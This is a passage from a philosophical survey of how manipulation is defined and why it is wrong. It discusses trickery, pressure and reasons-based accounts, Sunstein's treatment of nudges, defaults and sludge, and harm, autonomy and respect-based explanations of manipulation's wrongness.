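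Suppose Tonya thinks the new job is well worth a few days of Irving's bad temper, but on the third day she turns it down to get some peace. Irving has got her to act against her own view of what is best without changing that view. Gorin gives an even clearer case, in which a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. Under stress she gives in, and he gets the promotion.

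The account also distinguishes manipulation from bargaining. If Irving had offered Tonya enough money to make staying her best option, she would have made no mistake in accepting. Similarly, a robber's victim is usually right to hand over her money.

Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure always depends on weakness of will. He borrows a case from Barnhill in which you and your partner are arguing about a family camping trip you don't want to take. Your partner asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You decide, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them. Your partner has surely manipulated you, but without tricking you or relying on weakness of will.

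Noggle could reply that in 1996 he set aside cases in which someone changes the victim's circumstances without acting on the victim's mind. He compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. Barnhill also treats the camping trip as a separate kind of manipulation. But this reply doesn't answer another of Cohen's cases, in which you can't bring yourself to choose, although one option is plainly best for you by your own standards. A friend who is afraid you will miss your chance hurries and irritates you until you shout that you'll take it. He has acted directly on your state of mind, and you have made the right choice.

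Irving's threat to end the friendship raises the same difficulty. If Tonya cares more about the friendship than about the job, she may be right to stay, but Irving has still used emotional blackmail. Weakness of will probably explains much manipulative pressure, but not all of it.

### Interference with reasons

Other philosophers look at what manipulation does to a person's ability to respond to reasons. A common idea is that it bypasses reason altogether. A subliminal message to drink Coke would do this, if such messages worked as people imagine. But Tonya thinks about what Irving says and does, so none of his tactics would count as manipulation. Joseph Raz says more loosely that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". That sounds right about Irving, but it leaves open what perverting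 a decision involves.

Hanna suggests, more specifically, that manipulation, or at least some of it, uses nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Gorin thinks that rational means can be manipulative too. In his example, Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, expecting them to lead to Jacques's suicide, and they do. James relies on Jacques's reasoning and never interferes with it.

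Gorin therefore defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". His full definition, which Cohen examines in detail, requires deliberate, non-coercive influence and any one of these conditions:

- The manipulator believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
- He believes that she has sufficient reason, but that is not what motivates him.
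- Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets her to act on a different one.
- He uses a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons.

James is a manipulator on this definition whatever he thinks of Jacques's reasons, because he is acting for the money. But the definition also covers much innocent behaviour. Cohen points out that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder does not reliably track reasons. He also describes David, who truthfully tells Dina that a party would be good for her career, hoping she will bring a friend he wants to meet. Cohen thinks David's hopes would hardly matter if Dina had asked for his advice, but the same advice would look manipulative if he had sought her out, knowing that she was attracted to him. Gorin's conditions do not explain why it should matter who started the conversation.

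In 2025, Massimo Renzo defined manipulating people as "intentionally interfering with their efforts to adequately respond to their reasons", with the aim of making them either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. This definition avoids the trouble with the pat on the shoulder, because a friendly pat has no such aim. Renzo also stresses that manipulators exploit the target's ability to reason. This fits Iago well, since his plan depends on Othello drawing conclusions.

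The hard question for Renzo is which reasons count. Jacques responded well to the reasons he had according to his own beliefs. But if life without God is in fact worth living, James led him to disregard an excellent reason to stay alive. Whether James interfered with his cousin's response to reasons therefore depends on whether we judge those reasons by Jacques's beliefs or by the facts, so the dispute about standards arises here too.

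### Six cases compared

The table applies four of these definitions to six cases: Noggle's of 1996 (trickery), that of Faden and her co-authors (pressure short of coercion), Rudinow's final version (deception or weakness) and Renzo's (interference with reasons). The selective argument is another of Gorin's cases. A researcher recruiting terminally ill patients tells them truthfully that a new drug has worse side effects than the standard one but extends life twice as long. He does not tell them that this means two months instead of one.

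| Case | Trickery | Pressure | Deception or weakness | Interference with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago and Othello | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A guilt trip | If the influencer thinks the guilt excessive | Yes | If it plays on a weakness | If it aims to distort her judgement |
| Peer pressure to smoke | If the friends want him to overrate their approval | Yes | If it plays on a weakness | If it aims to distort his judgement |
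| A graphic smoking warning | No, if officials think the fear fits the danger | No | Only if fear of illness is a weakness | No, if it aims to help smokers act on their reasons |
| Dressing up for an interview | If the candidate wants the panel to overrate his clothes | No | If it plays on a weakness | If it aims to distort the panel's judgement |
| A true but selective argument | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |

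In the guilt trip example, Janice's father says that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she travels. In Barnhill's version, he really objects to the cost of the trip and knows that the guilt he causes is excessive, so Noggle's definition of manipulation applies. The definition would not apply if he were truly terrified and thought his daughter callous, although she would feel the same guilt and still cancel the trip. For Faden and her co-authors, his sincerity makes no difference if he has made it hard for her to refuse.

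Peer pressure is difficult to classify because a teenager has some reason to want his friends' approval. If they would drop him for refusing to smoke, he may be right about what he stands to lose. Noggle can say, as he does of the man who sulks, that the friends want the teenager to give their approval more weight than it deserves. But they may just want him to smoke, without having thought about how much their approval should matter to him.

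A candidate may wear a suit to an interview to show that he takes the job seriously, which is true and of some interest to the panel. Another may hope that his suit will distract the panel from his thin CV. Read strictly, Noggle's and Renzo's definitions make the second candidate a manipulator. Few people would call him one, probably because panels expect everyone to dress up and can allow for it.

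Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, suggests that deception gives a person's judgement false material, while misleading manipulation makes the judgement work badly. The researcher who argues selectively says nothing false. He relies on desperate patients seizing on the words "twice as long", so Rudinow could say that the researcher plays on a weakness even if he does not deceive them. A lawyer in court also picks the facts that suit her client, but the jury knows this and will hear from the other side. The patients have no reason to expect such selection from a medical researcher.

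### Where emotional appeals fall

A definition that counts every emotional appeal as manipulation is too broad. Faden and her co-authors come close to one elsewhere in their book, where they describe psychological manipulation as influence that works by "causing changes in mental processes other than those involved in understanding". Barnhill quotes this account and objects that it would make all flirting manipulative. It would presumably also cover the smoking warning and most appeals to sympathy.

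One might avoid this by counting emotional appeals as a kind of rational persuasion. But some emotional appeals are clearly manipulative, so we would still need a way to tell which.

Noggle's definition distinguishes manipulative appeals to emotion from other emotional appeals. If you describe starving children in vivid detail because you think I am giving their suffering less weight than it deserves, you are trying to improve my view of the situation. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". By contrast, suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some disappointment is reasonable, but Paul dislikes Mary and goads Peter into being angry with her. This is manipulation because Paul is trying to produce an emotion that he himself thinks is out of place.

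The same picture of a hungry child can therefore be an honest appeal or a manipulative one. One fundraiser may use it to show people how urgent the need is. Another may use it knowing most of the money will go on salaries and overheads, and hoping pity will keep donors from asking where it goes.

This seems broadly right, but an emotion can be appropriate even if someone produced it in an objectionable way. Barnhill describes a father who learns that his daughter has embezzled money and tells her repeatedly over a weekend that it was wrong and that she should return it. Barnhill says he isn't manipulating her, because she ought to feel guilty. Cohen points out that someone can also rub in a justified criticism manipulatively. If the father carried on until his daughter would have agreed to anything to make him stop, her deserving to feel guilty would not entirely excuse him.

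### A concept without sharp borders

Perhaps the definitions keep failing because "manipulation" has no single meaning. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that it shows "combinatorial vagueness". She listed features such as shrewdness, deceptiveness, pressure, ulterior motives and playing on nonrational impulses. None is necessary or sufficient, and no rule determines which combinations are enough. Barnhill finds this view tempting, and jokes that she will fall back on it when people produce counterexamples to her own definition.

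Cohen's 2025 theory is a more elaborate version of the same idea. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, one we apply to cases according to how closely they resemble clear examples. The cluster is united by the image of operating a person like a mechanism, which he calls "mechanification". The image fits better when the influencer intends to operate someone in this way, gets into the target's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, conceals what he is doing, produces effects she doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so there is no point at which manipulation begins.

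Iago has all of these features. A man who wears a suit to an interview has one or two at most, and he is doing what everyone expects. Cohen can also explain why some lies do not seem manipulative. In one of his examples, a passer-by asks a grumpy man on a street corner for directions, and the man says "No clue!" because he can't face a conversation. He deceives the passer-by, but he has no interest in how the passer-by's mind works and only wants him to go away.

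The image also supports Cohen's verdict on Daphne, who wants Gabby to choose an option that would benefit Daphne. Gabby does not object to the option but might just as easily choose another. So Daphne leads her to it in stages, giving her good reasons for each step and never mentioning the plan. Gabby reasons well throughout and ends up with something she was always willing to accept. Cohen thinks Daphne has still manipulated her, by using her as a pawn. This is a problem for Noggle and probably for Renzo, though the case is less clear than Cohen suggests. If Gabby found out, she might be annoyed, but she would have trouble saying what Daphne had done to her reasoning.

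This image is flexible enough to fit acts that nobody minds. A comedian who pauses before a punchline also gets into people's heads and sets off a reaction. Cohen can reply that the audience wants to laugh and expects the comedian to try to make them. But although he identifies features to look for, he gives no rule for how many are enough or how much each one counts, so two people who agree on all the facts about a guilt trip may still disagree about whether it was manipulation.

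That may be less of a defect with small cases. In one of Cohen's examples of everyday manipulation, a little girl refuses to change out of her pyjamas, and her parent tells her that if she can get dressed faster than he can, it will show that she is now "truly a grown up". He has influenced her thinking, used her wish to be older, and said something he doesn't quite believe. On Noggle's 1996 definition this is manipulation, since the parent is trying to give her a false belief. Cohen agrees, but he can also say that this manipulation is very different from Iago's.

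## How does Sunstein define manipulation, and when is a nudge manipulative?

A legislator who wants to forbid manipulation needs a clearer definition of it than two people discussing whether a parent manipulated a little girl into getting dressed, because companies need to know in advance what they may not do. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, worked on this problem for fifteen years. He and Richard Thaler introduced the idea of the nudge, and he later ran the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs under President Obama. He therefore has a stake in the answer, because if most nudges are manipulative, governments that took his advice have been manipulating their citizens.

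### How much reflection is enough?

In *Mad Men and Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein retells a television scene in which Don Draper pitches a campaign for Kodak's new slide projector. Draper shows the clients pictures of his own family, once happy and now broken, and tells them the projector takes people back to a place where they know they are loved. The clients cancel their meetings with other companies. Sunstein takes the scene to show that manipulation can happen without lies or deception, at least in their standard forms.

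Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, proposes that an attempt to influence what people choose is manipulative in so far as it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". He kept this definition in his 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*. Without the word "sufficiently", he argues, the definition would be far too broad. It could cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, or a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of same-sex couples.

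The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition makes manipulation a matter of degree, and how much reflection is enough depends on the choice. A driver who sees a deer warning sign needs hardly any, while someone choosing a mortgage needs a good deal. Sunstein treats a vivid presentation of one mortgage's advantages as a borderline case. He borrows a distinction from psychology between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Manipulators often target System 1 and try to bypass System 2. Sunstein rejects Barnhill's requirement that manipulation typically work against the target's interests, because someone can be manipulated into buying a car that they come to love.

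Whether an influence counts as manipulative under Sunstein's definition depends mostly on the added word, which he deliberately leaves open. Two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet is manipulative. To make progress, he suggests finding out what smokers understand after they have seen the picture. If many of them understand the risks better, there is a good argument that it isn't manipulative. This makes part of the dispute measurable, though someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough.

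The definition also covers only attempts to influence choices. Sunstein says that taking someone to lunch to cheer him up isn't manipulation if you aren't trying to affect his choices. Yet one of his own examples is a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer of them, and the same was true of negative posts. Facebook was testing whether it could change the emotions users expressed, and it is hard to say what choice it wanted them to make.

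Barnhill (2016) questioned the definition in a published commentary, and Sunstein credits her with the further difficulty that some responses, such as immediate attraction to another person, are properly automatic. Suppose a man wants his friend to lose interest in someone, so he mentions something disgusting whenever that person's name comes up. He seems to be manipulating her, but she wasn't deliberating and had no need to, so it is odd to complain that he failed to engage her deliberation. Sunstein admits that his definition may not cover such cases.

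### From engagement to respect

In *Defining Manipulation*, a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition depends on how the influencer treats someone as a thinker, whereas his earlier one depended on how far the influence engages her thinking. The debate over the first paper probably contributed to the change. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to seven commentaries, Sunstein wrote that nobody will understand manipulation without taking dignity into account.

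The new wording handles some cases better. Iago gets Othello to think hard, so his fault is better described as failing to respect Othello's deliberation than as failing to engage it enough. The cheerful friend is no longer a problem either, since one can respect a person's ability to decide without making her use it at every moment.

But respect is a moral idea, and Sunstein wants to define manipulation before judging it. He acknowledges that his definitions contain something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. This creates a problem when the police trick a kidnapper. In 2015 Sunstein said that they manipulate him justifiably, because he has forfeited his right to be treated with respect. But if the police owe him no respect, it is less clear that tricking him is a failure to respect him. Sunstein could reply that they disregard his capacity to choose and have an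 excellent reason for it. That seems right, but then "respect" has to mean something a person can be denied without being wronged.

In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein calls manipulation "a form of trickery that fails to treat people with respect" for their capacity for reflective choice. His example is telling people that he will be terribly sad if they don't like his book, and that he has two children and two dogs and doesn't know how he will cope. This is an open guilt trip that tricks nobody, so it doesn't fit his definition. The preface to his book *Manipulation* says more carefully that manipulation is often, but not always, a kind of trickery. Unlike Susser and colleagues, Sunstein does not require the influence to be hidden. He thinks people could fairly object to subliminal advertisements in a cinema even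 if the cinema had announced them.

Sunstein also stopped looking for a single definition, and the book offers two different accounts. Its chapter on social pressure concerns goods that people buy but wish did not exist. In the interview he describes research in which college students wanted $50 or $100 to stay off social media for a month. When asked what they would want if everyone else in their group stayed off too, many said they would pay for it. Sunstein calls this a product trap. A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there may have thought about it carefully, so a definition based on reflection hardly applies to her. The trap may be a serious problem, but it is doubtful that it counts as manipulation unless someone set it.

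### The well-meaning manipulator

Sunstein has two arguments against manipulation. One is broadly Kantian and appeals to autonomy and dignity. A manipulator makes other people instruments of his will, and it is humiliating for a competent adult to be treated like a child or a puppet. Sunstein imagines someone who uses the best research on social influence on her friends. Even if she gets them to do sensible things, she is no longer treating them as friends. The strength of the objection depends on people's roles. Employers expect job applicants to try to make a good impression, and voters expect campaigns to want their votes, but citizens may expect more from their government.

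The other argument concerns welfare. People usually know more than outsiders do about their own tastes and circumstances. In *Manipulation As Theft* (2022), Sunstein says that manipulation replaces their choices with those of outsiders "who lack critical information". The manipulator's choice of method is also some evidence that he wants something for himself, because he could try persuasion if he cared about the other person's interests.

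To test this argument, Sunstein imagines a manipulator who cares only about the people he manipulates, knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake. He concludes that, on grounds of welfare, we should celebrate such a person. The main qualification is that people may hate being manipulated if they find out, and their distress counts as a loss of welfare. The welfare argument therefore gives us a rule of thumb about the manipulators we are likely to meet, but it doesn't show that manipulation is bad in itself.

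Real people sometimes come close to the imaginary case. An alcoholic might ask his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to stop him drinking. Sunstein thinks his consent answers both objections. But suppose he hasn't asked, and she knows of a trick that would save his life only if he didn't see through it. The welfare argument now favours the trick, since she may well understand his drinking better than he does. Many people would forgive her, but he could still reasonably ask why she hadn't let him decide for himself, a complaint that only the argument from dignity explains.

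The claim that people know best also fits awkwardly with Sunstein's other work, since the case for nudging is that people predictably choose badly. In the interview he says that unreflective choices can make people's lives go worse, and that many people's brains treat their future self as a stranger. He could say that people usually know what they want but make mistakes pursuing it. That is plausible for a smoker who wants to quit, but less so for one who enjoys smoking and accepts the risk.

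In 2015 Sunstein combined the two arguments by sorting cases according to how manipulative the act is and whether the manipulator is benign and informed. A highly manipulative act by a benign and informed person is acceptable on welfare grounds but open to objection on grounds of autonomy and dignity. Even a mildly manipulative act is unacceptable if the manipulator is malign or uninformed. This last verdict is too strict, because it would make it unacceptable for a waiter to use a smile and a warm tone to sell you a dessert. The waiter probably doesn't know whether the dessert is good for you, and Sunstein himself treats waiters' tricks as mild.

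### A right not to be manipulated

In the 2015 paper, Sunstein argued that manipulation takes so many forms that a general legal ban would be vague and forbid too much, and that in the United States it would conflict with freedom of speech. He did support narrower measures against practices such as "teaser rates", the low introductory rates that draw people into expensive credit cards. Sunstein (2025) builds on those measures in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*. He argues for a moral right against manipulation in general and a legal right that would begin with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. He regards these practices as a kind of theft.

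The law needs only an approximate definition of manipulation because it can forbid particular practices rather than manipulation in general. In one of Sunstein's cases, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out compulsory fees that add another $90. A regulator can require the hotel to advertise the full price without settling whether nagging is manipulation. But companies can invent practices faster than legislators can list them. The comparison between manipulation and theft also works better for money than for opinions. If a campaign advertisement manipulates a man into fearing immigrants, he has been wronged, but it is hard to say what the campaign has stolen from him.

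Sludge is Sunstein's name for needless obstacles that make it hard to get what you want or to escape a bad deal. A customer can start a monthly service with one click, but must travel to an inconvenient office and sit through meetings to end it. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he calls sludge "manipulation by a thousand cuts", but only some sludge is manipulative. A customer who has decided to cancel has finished deliberating, and the obstacle only makes her decision harder to carry out, as a fee would. The company manipulates her if it hid the obstacle when she signed up, or if it counts on her putting the task off until she forgets. Sunstein accepts that the problem of sludge extends beyond manipulation. The distinction hardly matters for the law, because a rule that leaving must be as easy as joining would deal with both manipulative and non-manipulative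 sludge.

Sunstein is broadly optimistic about artificial intelligence, which he thinks could give people information they lack and help them overcome their biases. But he also describes a platform whose AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, and says that some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted. Such a system may predict a user's behaviour better than she can, which weakens one part of his welfare argument. Predicting her clicks is still different from knowing what is good for her, and the platform aims to keep her watching. Sunstein leaves open whether the remedy should be law or disclosure and social norms when algorithms exploit individual weaknesses to sell things. The case of the insecure teenager and the skin cream suggests that disclosure alone would not be enough.

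### Labels, survival rates, shelves and defaults

Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2*, concludes that "most nudges are not manipulative, but some of them cross the line." Calorie labels are among the easiest to defend because they give people a relevant fact and leave them to decide what to do with it. Still, someone has selected that fact, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nutrition information may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. Sunstein finds complaints stronger when a label draws attention to something that gives no objective reason for concern, as critics say of compulsory labels on genetically modified food. That complaint has little force against calorie labels, since calories do matter to health.

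The surgeon's case is harder. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% survive it than if told that 10% die. Sunstein reaches different verdicts on two similar cases. He thinks officials manipulate people, at least mildly, if they warn that a risk will triple when it would rise from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. He thinks officials probably aren't manipulating people if they stress what households lose by wasting energy instead of what they would gain by saving it, because people can still assess the overall effect.

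The surgeon's patient can also work out the missing figure, which nobody could do from the word "triple". But a decision about surgery calls for more thought than one about loft insulation, and if the surgeon chooses his words to get consent, he is relying on the patient not to think about the other 10%. This looks mildly manipulative by Sunstein's definition. Giving both figures would remove most of the objection.

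*Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) uses a similar example to argue that a nudged person can still reason well. Parmer adds that this raises another worry, because designers of nudges can then rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' goals. The patient might reason soundly from the survival rate to consent, as the surgeon had planned.

A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level may get people to take an apple without thinking. But choosing lunch doesn't call for much reflection, and the crisps are in plain sight on the next shelf, so the placement probably isn't manipulative by Sunstein's definition. If it isn't, then it isn't manipulative when a crisp manufacturer pays for the eye-level shelf either. The cafeteria and the manufacturer serve different people's interests, which matters for Sunstein's welfare argument but doesn't affect how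 much customers reflect.

A default is what happens if someone makes no choice. Sunstein considers a city that requires utilities to supply clean energy unless customers opt out to save money. Some customers stay because they take the default as a recommendation, which gives them something to think about. Others stay out of inertia, and he concedes that in a sense the officials are exploiting System 1. He still argues that the default is not manipulative as long as the officials hide nothing. An opt-in rule would exploit inertia too, and there is evidence that people reject defaults they really dislike when opting out is easy.

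This is persuasive for a pension plan that employees can leave with a single form. But automatic enrolment is also one of Sunstein's examples of manipulation as theft, and it relies on the same inertia. The pension differs from a subscription that quietly starts charging in how openly the terms are stated, how easy it is to leave and who gains. Sunstein (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Ethical Nudging*, where he says that "dark patterns", designs that can trick people out of time and money, are nudges that might count as manipulation. The clean energy default is harder to defend than the pension, because a customer who never notices it may pay more for a benefit that goes mostly to other people.

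### The crowded train

Sunstein's reply about opt-in rules is a version of a common defence of nudging, which is that choosing an influence deliberately isn't manipulation, because some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to state the risk somehow, and even if he gives both figures, one must come first. Similarly, any display has to put something at eye level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the accidental influences always affecting our choices do not license anyone to use such influences on purpose. It gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. The rival was bound to get bumped by someone, but that doesn't excuse Jones.

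The story does show that the defence fails as it stands. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, likewise argue that policymakers take on responsibilities when they intervene intentionally in citizens' lives. But Jones could innocently have stood still. A surgeon who knows how the two phrasings affect patients has no such option, because he knows roughly what effect he will have whichever he puts first. He can still avoid choosing a phrasing to influence the patient, for example by always giving both figures in the same order. An employer can avoid a default altogether by requiring new staff to tick yes or no. So the defence excuses people for having some frame or default, but they still need a good reason for picking the one that steers others towards the choice they want.

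### Accepting that some nudges manipulate

In 2014, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to nudging on grounds of dignity. He asked what becomes of "the self-respect we invest in our own willed actions" when others manipulate so many of our choices for our own good. Sunstein thought the worry was exaggerated for nudges, because most of them inform or remind people, but he called the question legitimate in many other contexts.

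Other defenders of nudging concede more. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson separates the question of when nudging is manipulative from whether that makes it bad. He also points out that manipulation is consistent with a person's autonomy if she consented to it in the right way. Nys and Engelen (2017) argue in *Judging Nudging* that nudging people for the sake of their own health can be justified. They deny that nudges are necessarily manipulative, and they think some manipulative nudges may still be justified.

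Sunstein takes this view of frightening pictures on cigarette packets. If they are manipulative, he would defend them because they save many lives that plain facts would not. He adds that the tobacco industry was first to use pictures this way, showing happy, attractive smokers, so the government may be entitled to respond with similar methods. If most smokers told their government that they wanted help to stop, he thinks that would come close to consent. But he recognises that a majority cannot consent for everyone. Smokers who know the risks, enjoy smoking and never asked for help would still see the pictures every time they opened a packet.

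## Why is manipulation wrong, when it is wrong?

Sunstein defends frightening cigarette packets even if they are manipulative, which assumes that the moral objection to manipulation can be outweighed. Philosophers disagree about what the objection is and how strong it is.

### How strong is the objection?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests whether manipulation is absolutely wrong by giving Tonya and Irving new roles. Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and means to stay silent until it explodes, and Irving is the FBI interrogator who has to find it. Suppose he plays on her vanity until she tells him where it is. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, he would have acted wrongly however many lives he saved. Kant notoriously said this about lying, but few philosophers want to say it about manipulation.

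If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, the lives at stake outweigh the wrong of manipulating Tonya, and perhaps her murderous aim does too. But Irving still has a reason not to manipulate her, so he should use an honest method if one would work as well. A weaker view holds that manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning that it is presumed wrong but some situations cancel the presumption completely. If Tonya's conduct cancels it, Irving has no moral reason to prefer the honest method.

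Most people would probably want an interrogator to try honest methods before manipulative ones, but that doesn't settle whether manipulation is wrong in itself, because they may be thinking of innocent suspects or of what a habit of trickery does to interrogators. In *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), Patricia Greenspan discusses the routine in which one officer bullies a suspect so that he will turn gratefully to a kinder one. She thinks the suspect may have no reasonable objection if he has shown that nothing more straightforward will move him. A suspect who would have responded to plain reasons, however, can resent that nobody offered him any.

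Games are better evidence for the weaker view. A footballer who looks left and passes right misleads the defender on purpose, and it would be odd to say that the value of winning outweighed a moral reason not to. Marcia Baron has defended a view that combines the other two. On her view, there is always a presumption against manipulation, but some settings, such as games, defeat it, and manipulation is then not wrong at all. Otherwise, manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though a great enough good can still justify it.

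This seems the best of the four positions, though it leaves open where the bomber belongs. Sophie Gibert describes a similar case, in which a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. She thinks the negotiator owes him no apology afterwards, and that this counts against calling the manipulation even pro tanto wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is plainly wrong by default. On Parmer's view, the hostage taker has forfeited a claim that other people keep. The same is presumably true of the bomber.

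### Harm

Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Iago destroys Othello, and other manipulators draw people into exploitative contracts or keep them in abusive relationships. But the nurse who flirts with a patient until he takes his heart medicine does him good, and many people would still prefer her to have found another way. And if harm were all that mattered, showing that nudges make people better off would settle the argument about them.

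In Greenspan's example, Tom Sawyer has to whitewash a fence and pretends to enjoy it so much that his friends pay him for a turn. She sees no harm in this, though the boys would still have something to laugh off if they found out. An account based only on harm can't explain what that is, and Sunstein's welfare argument likewise gives no reason to object to a manipulator who really does know best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, hardly anyone argues that manipulation is wrong only because it does harm, though harm plausibly makes it worse.

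### Autonomy

Many philosophers say instead that manipulation undermines autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided, after careful thought, to leave an abusive partner, and some weeks later is tempted to go back. Irving keeps her away by making her feel guilty about the friends who helped her leave. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, because he is protecting her own decision. Yet it would have been better if he had kept her away without using guilt.

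Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could deny that Irving did anything wrong, even in one respect. Or she could say that he reduced Tonya's autonomy that evening but increased it overall. That would explain both why he had a reason to look for another method and why he was justified. The second answer is more plausible, but it assumes that one person may reduce another's autonomy at one time in order to increase it overall. People who think Tonya was entitled to make that evening's decision herself will reject this assumption.

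Sarah Buss made a more radical objection in 2005, arguing that when we have a duty not to manipulate or deceive one another, this has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her first argument is that manipulators leave their targets able to choose, and usually need them to make their own choice for the plan to work. Her second is that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulative influence, because so much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves manipulation and may require it. Early in a courtship, people hide how keen they are and arrange meetings that look accidental.

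The first argument works only if autonomy is just the ability to choose. Othello keeps that ability, but Iago deceives him into killing an innocent wife when he means to punish a guilty one. A person whose false beliefs defeat her aims has lost some control over her life, even if her values and ability to reason are intact.

In reply to the second argument, defenders of autonomy can say that manipulation an autonomous person would accept is not the wrongful kind. This concedes less than it may seem to, because the test is still whether the person would agree. Defenders can also still object to some courtships. A woman might not mind that a man arranged to bump into her, but mind very much that he had studied and copied her late father's mannerisms. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, Eric Cave argues on grounds of autonomy that some seduction is prima facie immoral even if it involves no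 force or fraud and takes no advantage of anyone's desperation.

Greenspan thinks that manipulation can violate a person's autonomy without controlling that person's actions. She imagines an administrator who always comes to you looking agitated and brings up serious matters just before you have to teach, so that you will agree in a hurry. You eventually notice the pattern and stop agreeing on the spot. Greenspan says he still violates your autonomy, because he introduces distractions into your thinking. He does wrong you, but if you decide just as you would have anyway, it is more natural to say that he has failed to respect your autonomy than that he has reduced it.

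### Using people as things

Another explanation is that manipulation is wrong because it shows that kind of disrespect, treating a person as a device to operate. In 1995 Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator "is interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". He will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works. This recalls Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. Thomas Hill finds in Kant's discussion of respect the idea that we should reason with others instead of using nonrational techniques to influence them.

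Taken strictly, that idea would forbid too much. Greenspan describes a friend who cheers you up by steering the conversation towards what is going well in your life. She is working on your mood, and telling you so might spoil the effect, but few people would feel treated as a thing. Cohen's account of manipulation in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) centres on the image of operating a machine, but Cohen denies that manipulating someone in this sense necessarily disrespects her.

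In his version, also from 2025, Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator takes over the target's agency and turns it against itself. This argument does not depend on a contrast between reason and feeling. If Irving hid Tonya's car keys to stop her going back to her partner, he would bypass her judgement, but when he manipulates her, he uses her judgement to stop her. On Kant's view, rational agency is central to a person's humanity, so this is an especially clear way of using her humanity as a means. It may also explain why people who discover they were manipulated often feel foolish as well as wronged.

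One might object that Irving was serving Tonya's ends, not his own. Renzo answers that even a well-meaning manipulator imposes an end, namely that the other person achieve her goal. The manipulator doesn't leave her free to decide whether or how to pursue it.

This answer proves less than Renzo needs. If Irving had talked Tonya out of going back with true and relevant reasons, he would also have wanted a particular result and relied on her judgement to produce it. Rick, the charity worker, does the same when he asks Valerie for a donation. So using someone's reasoning for your own purpose can't be enough to make manipulation wrong. The wrong must lie in getting the person to reason badly, and then, as with Renzo's definition, we need to know which reasons that person should have responded to.

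### Mistakes and vices

If manipulation works by inducing mistakes, as Noggle holds, then it is bad because mistakes are bad. This explanation applies to the patient as well as to Othello, because a nurse's flirting is a poor reason for taking medicine even if the medicine helps.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, supposes that Desdemona really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. Noggle could say that Othello still made a mistake by treating a misplaced handkerchief as proof. It is harder for Noggle to explain why manipulation feels like a violation. An accountant who misreads a figure may lead her client into an expensive mistake, but the client feels annoyed rather than violated. Cohen doubts that mistakes have the kind of badness that could explain the feeling of violation. Noggle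 might reply that causing a mistake on purpose is worse than causing one by accident, just as it is worse to break someone's leg on purpose. That is true, but then the manipulator's purpose explains much of the wrong, and Noggle would need to say more about what is wrong with that purpose.

In a 2003 paper, Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of character in Aristotle's sense, an excess in how much, how, when and for what ends someone tries to influence other people. At the other extreme is the person who won't interfere when he should, such as a host who lets a drunk guest drive home. She later added that someone can manipulate without realising it, if he wants his way and is reckless about how he gets it.

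In one of Kate Manne's examples, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks don't give her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend this. Joan still seems manipulative, but a definition of manipulation that required a deliberate plan would exclude her.

But too much influence is not always manipulation. Robbers also go too far in influencing others, and so does a man who keeps offering sound arguments to someone who has asked him to stop. Besides, Tonya's complaint about Irving is about what he did to her, and she would have the same complaint if he had acted entirely out of character.

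### The terms of a relationship

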